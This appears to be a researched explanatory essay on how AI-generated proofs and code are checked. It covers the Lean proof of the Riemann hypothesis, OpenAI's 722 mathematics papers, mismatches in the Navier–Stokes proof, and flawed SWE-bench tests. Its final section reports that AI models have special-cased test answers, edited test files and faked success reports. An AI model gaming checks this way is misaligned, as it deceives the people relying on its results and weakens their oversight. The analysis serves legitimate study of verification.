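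Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, while studying the zeta function. For any *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, so ζ(2) is about 1.645. Multiplying 1/(1 − 1/*p*ˢ) over all primes *p* gives the same value, which is why the function contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, such as one near ½ + 14.13*i*.

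Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, which grows roughly like *x* to the power σ if the zero has real part σ. These zeros come in pairs, with real parts σ and 1 − σ, so if one lies off the line with real part ½, one of the pair has a real part above ½ and makes the error larger. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the line.

Calculations had placed more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function on the critical line, but that was weak evidence for the hypothesis. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, also passed every numerical test until Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

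### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean library. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he had used his expertise to steer Claude through repeated attempts, until the model went beyond what he could follow. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the library, with no comments to explain them.

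There was no full written paper. Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version would be more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier notes. Alpöge was far better qualified than most of them, but given that record, the base rate *p* was still close to zero, so nearly all the confidence in the proof had to come from the checks.

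### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had posted four questions on the Xena blog to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker. In a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

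Only people can judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it. It fits on two lines:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(*s*) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any later negative even number, |
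| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time. Without the clause excluding negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The clause excluding 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, while the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's version of ζ(1) is about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If Mathlib's value had happened to be 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Since the value isn't 0, the clause is unnecessary.

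Once a sound checker has accepted a proof, the main worry is that a mistake has made the statement too easy to prove. A mistake that made the statement false is less of a concern, because false statements have no proofs. If Mathlib's ζ were by mistake a function that is never zero, the definition in the table would hold automatically, and we would learn nothing about primes from it. So a careful reader also has to check the definition of ζ.

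Robin's inequality, which mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, provides a way to cross-check that reading. Maier reports that combining the proof with an earlier formalization gives this inequality. Under the inequality, the sum of the divisors of any *n* above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of ζ can instead read the formal statement of Robin's inequality, which needs no complex numbers.

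The release also contains statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes leaving a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Together, these statements form one version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They were new, so fewer people had studied them. Two of them cover only zeros with real parts strictly between 0 and 1, and Artificial Wasteland shows that some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Mathematicians normally exclude those zeros too, but a reader has to know this to judge the statements.

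Compiling the code mostly requires a big enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 GB. Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same exported proof file.

A large library could redefine a term, so a theorem with a familiar name might state something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. Two programs, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared this statement with that of the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the two were identical.

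Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept the most detailed public record of the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by the evening of 20 November:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all of them |
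| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all, five of them after he raised a limit on computing steps |

The three axioms are part of ordinary mathematics in Lean. One makes two statements equal when each implies the other, another allows choosing an object from any collection that is not empty, and the third makes related objects equal after they are grouped together. An unfinished step would have added a fourth axiom to the list.

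Maier notes that on the morning of 22 November, a day after the joint statement, Lean's own kernel had still not finished checking the whole exported file, although it had accepted every module separately. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because it uses a type definition they did not support.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did too, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic is also the company behind the proof, so checks run with its agent are not ideally independent. But Sutherland and Rubinstein both published their logs, Rubinstein also published his scripts, and Sutherland posted the exported proof, which anyone with about 100 GB of memory can recheck.

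People therefore had to read only the formal statements and the Mathlib definitions those statements use. Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines, including the axioms but not the Mathlib definitions, which most readers take on trust.

### A written proof posted the same day

A human proof of the same result appeared within hours of Alpöge's. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) released a draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months and given extensive feedback, and Vakil said it looked good so far. The plan had been to spend a year improving the writing before announcing it.

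*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the draft's length as 940 pages and quotes an update that Vakil added about eight hours later. Several people had reported problems in the argument that they found with the help of AI models. The problems may not be fatal, and Vakil had presented the draft as unfinished.

Still, the episode shows how hard it is to estimate *f* for expert reading. Conrad is an outstanding judge of such arguments, but after he had spent months on the draft, other readers reported problems in an afternoon. The Lean proof does not show that the draft's argument is sound, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

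### Relying on a check too long to read

In a 1979 paper, "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem is empirical. He wrote that proofs are convincing, that someone could write them out in a formal language, and that they are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check the whole argument. Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest genius, Simon, at first proves his theorems and later only announces them. His colleagues start accepting "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

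The Riemann proof is even further from being surveyable. At an optimistic ten seconds a line, one person would need more than twenty working years to read its 17 million lines. But Alpöge published a complete formal argument, whereas Simon's colleagues had nothing to inspect. Anyone can look up a single step, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, have checked every step. (The four colour theorem now has a formal proof too, as Hales notes.) Publishing and repeatedly checking the proof makes the premise about reliability much easier to defend, but doesn't remove it. Sutherland's page, which records running times, exit codes and repeated trials, looks a lot like a laboratory record.

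Tyler Burge replied to Tymoczko in a 1998 paper, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". A mathematician needs eyesight to read a proof on paper, but the proof has no premise about eyesight. Burge argued that seeing a result on a screen likewise gives a person access to reasoning without being part of the grounds for the result. He had already defended a similar view of testimony, that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. On this view, a student can know a theorem *a priori* by learning it from someone who has the proof.

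The kernel bugs of 2026 had raised a doubt, and removing it took evidence that the fixes were in place and that other checkers agreed. This evidence came from experience, which seems to favour Tymoczko. A defender of Burge could answer that removing a doubt is different from supplying a ground for belief. If someone suspects that she was too tired to follow a proof and then remembers that she slept well, the memory removes her doubt, but her ground for believing the theorem is still the proof. Con-leche also supports Burge's side, since its users can point to a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as well as to its track record.

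Burge's reply works for a person who hears that the theorem is proved and has no special reason for suspicion. Tymoczko's description seems closer to the truth for the people who did the verifying. They could not take the checkers' reliability for granted, because that was what they were testing.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, sets a stricter standard in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which he wrote about AI-generated proofs from OpenAI a week before Alpöge's release. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

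Friedman's reason comes from how mathematicians use doubt. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line that meets it in three will fail, and the failed attempt will show them why the claim is true. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. A proof assistant can fill the sceptic's role mechanically, but the person who receives its result hasn't gone through the doubting.

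Most people who heard about the Riemann proof accepted it on "authority", relying on Sutherland, the joint statement or a newspaper. The word fits less well for someone who reads the statement, downloads the exported file and runs a checker, because that person doesn't take anyone's word that the run succeeded. But they still depend on whoever examined the checker's code and Mathlib's definitions. And if knowledge requires personal study, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite in their own papers. Friedman's standard is a better test of whether a mathematician has mastered a result than of whether she may rely on it.

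De Toffoli and Duede raise a related objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and that this is how they came to justify mathematical beliefs. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle each can check a proof alone. Their objection fits awkwardly with Duede and Davey's defence of formally checked proofs that nobody can read. The two are compatible if the objection is that the Riemann proof fails to give mathematicians what they want from a proof, not that the theorem is still in doubt.

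### Finding out why it is true

For some purposes, it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true without understanding the proof. Thousands of published results assumed it or its generalisation, and those covered by the release no longer depend on an unproved assumption. One is a fast test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976, a stricter relative of the remainder test that 91 passes with *a* = 3. If the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, any number *n* that passes Miller's test for every *a* up to 2(ln *n*)² must be prime. For a 135-digit factor of RSA-896, that means trying about 190,000 values of *a*, which a laptop can do.

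Mathematicians who want to extend the proof, or use its ideas on another problem, need to understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the release, Terence Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked the proof last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. Tao expected the digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help. Earlier in the year, he had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for the work that follows, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026).

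On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a much shorter rewrite of the proof in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact edition is less than half a percent of the original length, and one person could read it in a little over five weeks at ten seconds a line. Rubinstein reports that its five theorems have the same statements as before and that six kernels, including Lean's own, accepted it on 26 November after a five-hour run. A paper proof rewritten this drastically would normally have to be refereed again from the beginning. Sernau's team could cut as much as they liked without asking anyone to trust the cuts, because the old checkers could test the new proof against the old statement. A small gap remains because the two versions use different editions of Mathlib, and Sutherland has not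 formally checked that every underlying definition still means the same.

Others have been working out the structure of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps:

- Certain sums over primes and their powers stay below roughly √*x* throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*³ᐟ², for arbitrarily large *Y*.
- A zero with real part greater than ½ would push those sums above the limit somewhere in such a range, so there are no zeros of that kind.
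- Because zeros come in pairs with real parts σ and 1 − σ, there are none on the other side of the line either.

Lean has separately checked that the hypothesis follows from the limit on the sums. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that limit, which draws on several deep areas of modern number theory.

Rubinstein is writing a fuller account for readers trained in classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The account derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions. In the 22 November version, none of the thirteen has a complete written proof, and Rubinstein lists the facts that the account still takes from the Lean code.

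## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and what their checks covered

OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, six weeks before the Riemann proof appeared. Dozens of people rechecked the Riemann proof within days, but there were too many of the earlier results for anyone to examine so closely. More than half of the papers had no Lean proof, and some of the Lean proofs proved a different theorem from the one in the paper.

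### Counting the Lean proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an AI model it had not released. OpenAI considers 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

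OpenAI released Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to add more. In its notes on the release, OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online guide to part of the release.

Published counts of the Lean proofs seem to disagree. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 papers, or 22%. Leech and colleagues give 42%, excluding incomplete proofs. In his Xena post of 12 November, Kevin Buzzard says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with code.

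Most of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. The *OpenAI Math Collection* groups papers on the same problem into families and marks a family as having Lean code without showing which papers the code belongs to. If the 162 are problems rather than papers, they make up 44% of the 372 problems, close to the other two percentages. At the release's average of about two papers per problem, they would account for roughly 310 papers, near Buzzard's figures. Some of the remaining difference may come from code that OpenAI added after October.

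### One sign error and three withdrawn papers

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but none of the three papers had Lean code.

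A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI revised 14 other papers, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements and clarifying some assumptions. A spokesperson said the company tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal for research mathematics. Buzzard, posting five weeks later, still reports three withdrawals.

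These 17 papers are about 2% of the release, but the share with errors may be much higher, because hardly anyone could have read most of the papers by then.

An error can also spread further in this release than in ordinary publishing, because many of the papers depend on one another. One paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page argument uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A complete Lean proof would have to prove those results or list them as assumptions.

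### A Lean proof of Corollary 5.4

Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38, roughly one in eight, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that it covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

His example is paper 194, in which OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture for every kind and dimension of ring it covers. These rings are algebraic systems that can describe a curve or surface near a point. Each has a *multiplicity*, a whole number that is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself once. In 1960 Christer Lech conjectured that extending one of these rings to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way never lowers the multiplicity.

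The main theorem in the Lean code, however, is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. Anyone who wants to rely on the conjecture has to read the parts of the argument that the corollary doesn't cover, as they would for a paper without any code.

Running more checkers would not reveal this gap. The repository has a file for Comparator, a program that compares a proved theorem with a separately written statement, but for paper 194 that file contains the corollary. The comparison can therefore succeed, and every kernel can accept the proof, with all the checkers working correctly. To find the gap, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the paper's main theorem.

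theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mastodon, believes that the code for one of the more prominent results, the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, leaves out the main theorem, as paper 194's code does. The homotopy hypothesis is a well-known conjecture relating shapes to algebra.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong thing

Even code meant to state the main theorem may state something else. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. His Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

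This mistake is harmless when someone is trying to prove the theorem, but it is dangerous when nobody knows whether a conjecture is true and a model may try to prove or disprove it. If Fermat's theorem were still open, a model could submit *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 as a counterexample to Buzzard's version, and Lean would correctly accept it. People would then hear that an AI system had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a practical concern because Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

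A mistake can also leave a statement true but far too easy. Suppose the author restricts the numbers to positive ones but types *a* in place of *b*, so that the statement becomes *a*ⁿ + *a*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ, or 2*a*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. The number of times 2 divides *c*ⁿ is a multiple of *n*, while the number of times it divides 2*a*ⁿ is one more than a multiple of *n*, so 2*a*ⁿ and *c*ⁿ can't be equal. Lean would accept a formal version of this short proof, whereas Fermat's theorem itself took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

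The false-acceptance rate *f* in the acceptance formula depends on what counts as a wrong answer. A sound kernel has an *f* of zero for the formal statement. For the intended question, *f* also includes every case where the formal statement is easier than the intended one or different from it. These cases may be more common when a generator keeps trying until Lean accepts something than when they arise only from honest mistakes, because an easy statement is the first to be proved.

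### Five lines that rest on 5,600

A person who knows Lean can quickly spot the mistake in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. Some of OpenAI's statements are nearly as easy to read. One result is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a major advance until the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded it in November. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think a trick is unlikely.

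The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder case. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof in 2026. The statement is only five lines long, but it builds on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet.

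Reading 5,600 lines at ten seconds each takes about two working days, and an expert would need far longer to check that each definition describes the right group. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups. He thinks that Axiom's code proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence rules out only mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving out a sporadic group. If one definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

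Small test theorems can help people find loose definitions. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so one test could be a formal proof that any group satisfying the Lean definition has exactly that many. Artificial Wasteland did something similar for the Riemann hypothesis, proving 32 short theorems about what its formal statements do and don't include. People still have to choose good tests, but reading a few dozen short theorems is much easier than reading thousands of lines of definitions.

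An open problem has no proof that could serve as evidence. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. If an AI system proves or disproves that statement, someone will have to work out what the result settles.

According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. The checking requires mathematicians who know each field, and not all of them want to do it. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for the papers and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted their statement.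 Checkers also have no named author to consult, because OpenAI listed only itself as the author of each paper. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls this practice highly unusual.

### Two proofs of the Navier–Stokes result

A month before releasing the 722 papers, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The result is that a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. The repository with the Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes formal proofs of two of the outcomes listed in the prize problem, one for a fluid filling all of space and one for a flow that repeats periodically. Scientific American reported that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

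But there are two proofs, one in Lean and one in an ordinary paper, and Lean checked only the first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they differ.

They show how this can happen with a problem simple enough to do by hand, proving that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof even though the written one was still wrong.

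A model that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it need not preserve the original argument. If that argument has a gap, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Even if the argument is sound, a different one may be easier to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare particular passages with the code, which took a little over three minutes each time. They then went through the mathematics themselves, which was slow.

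The first concerns a lemma about solving an equation for an unknown function. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the given function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it does not prove the lemma as written. The lemma looks correct. Solving the equation uses one derivative, and the other three make the terms of an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid shrink like 1/distance³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative to get 1/distance⁴, and it still reaches the final theorem.

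The other departure is larger and occurs in the proof that two solutions must be the same, where the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound. The paper also relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use.

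### What the mismatches put in doubt

Three separate claims are at stake, and the phrase "checked in Lean" can suggest all of them at once.

| Claim | Who or what can check it | Position of Bastounis and colleagues on Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem has a valid proof | Proof checkers | They accept it |
| The formal theorem means what people intended | People who read the statement and its definitions | They accept it |
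| The written argument is correct | Mathematicians who read the paper | They say Lean gives no assurance of this, but they don't claim to have found an error |

So their paper doesn't cast doubt on the solution to the prize problem. It matters to anyone who wants to use the written proof, for example by citing the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives, because Lean never checked that lemma. The same caution applies to the written proofs in OpenAI's other papers, including those of the 250 or so theorems for which the code does state the main result.

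Bastounis and colleagues go further and say that the formal proof is no evidence about whether the written one is correct, which seems too strong. The formal proof shows that the theorem is true, so the written proof at least doesn't reach a false conclusion, and Lean has checked any of its lemmas that match the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues examined two estimates closely but did not count how many of the others match, so the overlap could be large or small.

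One could also treat the Lean code as the original. *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (Villatoro, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution as written in Lean and discusses its translation into human language. If a model wrote a new paper from the Lean proof, the paper's argument would probably stay closer to what Lean had checked. Bastounis and colleagues answer that someone would still have to confirm that the new text matches the code. This is true, but there is less reason to change the argument when translating from Lean, because the argument already works.

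### Can any translator always be faithful?

The same paper contains a theorem about the limits of translation. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook author who chooses a polynomial equation containing a number *n* and several other unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial if *r* exists. But some equations have a solution for every *n*, so neither *N* nor *r* exists.

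The equation *x* + *y* = *n* has a solution for every *n*, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number the author never defined.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator has to refuse such a passage, so it has to determine whether *N* exists. They prove that no algorithm can always do this when the equation has nine or more other unknowns. Even a machine that could predict whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no computer can do, would sometimes fail. They also construct increasingly hard versions of the problem, without limit, and conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem in their classification.

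The mathematics doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A translator can write the assumption into the statement: "there is a smallest such *n*, and the *r* defined from it satisfies the identity." In 1905, Bertrand Russell proposed reading phrases of the form "the so-and-so" this way. The statement has a clear meaning whether or not *N* exists, so the translator can write it down without solving the hard problem. It may be impossible to find out whether the statement is true, but that can also be the case for a statement everyone understands.

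The theorem also concerns a translator that gives a verdict on every text and is never wrong. It doesn't apply to one that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to do this. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where both versions of each estimate are well defined.

Bastounis and colleagues' evidence from practice is more worrying. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Besides running Lean, its system used other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who went through them, could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry material, the system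 had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion, and Bastounis and colleagues chose which ones to quote. But if McCarthy is right about that book, the AI judges approved wrong translations so often that their approval was worthless there.

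## AI-written software that passes tests or meets a proved specification

Few programs come with a proof. Programmers and AI coding agents usually test code by running it on some inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. A failed test shows that the code or the test is wrong, but a passed test is weaker evidence because users will supply inputs it didn't cover. In 2026, AI models also began to prove on a large scale that programs meet a specification on every input. These proofs remove the need to sample inputs, but they cover only what someone wrote into the specification.

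### Why wrong programs pass tests

Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function returns the correct answer for 2023, 2024 and 2028. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function returns the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. It gives three wrong answers in any 400 consecutive years. Ten tests on randomly chosen years would miss the fault with probability 0.93, and reducing that probability below 0.05 would take about 400 such tests.

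A programmer who knows the calendar needs only one test, on the year 1900. Popper's advice to choose tests that a wrong theory would probably fail works well here, but following it requires some idea of how the program might be wrong. The false-acceptance rate *f* of a test suite (the collection of tests for a program) therefore depends on whether its author foresaw the mistake. People mostly write tests with human mistakes in mind, and a model may make different ones.

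### Patches that passed and patches that maintainers wanted

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a real bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). The model doesn't see the tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

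For a review published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three of these projects read 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 problems. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict the reviewers were. To measure their strictness, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. The adjustment divides the approval rate for AI-written patches by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

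Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The value of *f* depends on which of these count as errors. Suppose 60% of a model's patches pass, and half of the passing ones and all of the failing ones are unfit to merge. Out of 100 patches, 70 are then unfit, and 30 of those 70 passed, so *f* is about 0.43 when the question is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. It is lower when the question is whether the patch fixes the bug, because patches rejected only for style no longer count as errors.

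The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a second chance. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally run. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so "half" may well be out of date. The gap between the two questions remains, because the tests still don't measure whether a patch is readable.

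### Tests that reject correct code

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One problem was to make the program pylint read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

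The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The maintainers found bad tests less often. They would have accepted a failing patch for only one of the 27 problems they reviewed, though this sample is small and comes from three projects.

With ordinary tests, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness when the true-acceptance rate *t* is low. If half the candidates are correct and the false-acceptance rate *f* is 0.05, an accepted candidate is correct with probability 0.95 when every correct candidate passes, but 0.67 when only one correct candidate in ten passes.

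OpenAI's audit also found that models had been exposed to some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. A memorized fix is probably correct, so this is no reason to distrust the patch. But it makes the pass rate a poor guide to the base rate *p* on new problems, which have no existing fix to reproduce.

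For these reasons OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers, in a separate review, found 34.1% broken. This audit did look for tests that let incomplete work through. The engineers chose that as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Overly weak tests are probably harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a strict test produces a failure that somebody can investigate.

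### Code written for the tests

A program can also pass because its author wrote it to satisfy the tests rather than to do the task. If the tests for a prime-number function try only 2, 3, 4, 9 and 17, a function that answers "prime" for 2, 3 and 17 and "not prime" for everything else passes them all. AI developers have seen models write special cases like this, edit the test files, and make a program report success before the tests have run.

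Many coding models learn partly by writing programs and getting the same reward whenever the tests pass, whether the program solves the task or exploits a gap in the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit these gaps. Such a model could then do so on problems it has never seen, whereas AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scorer for one problem at a time.

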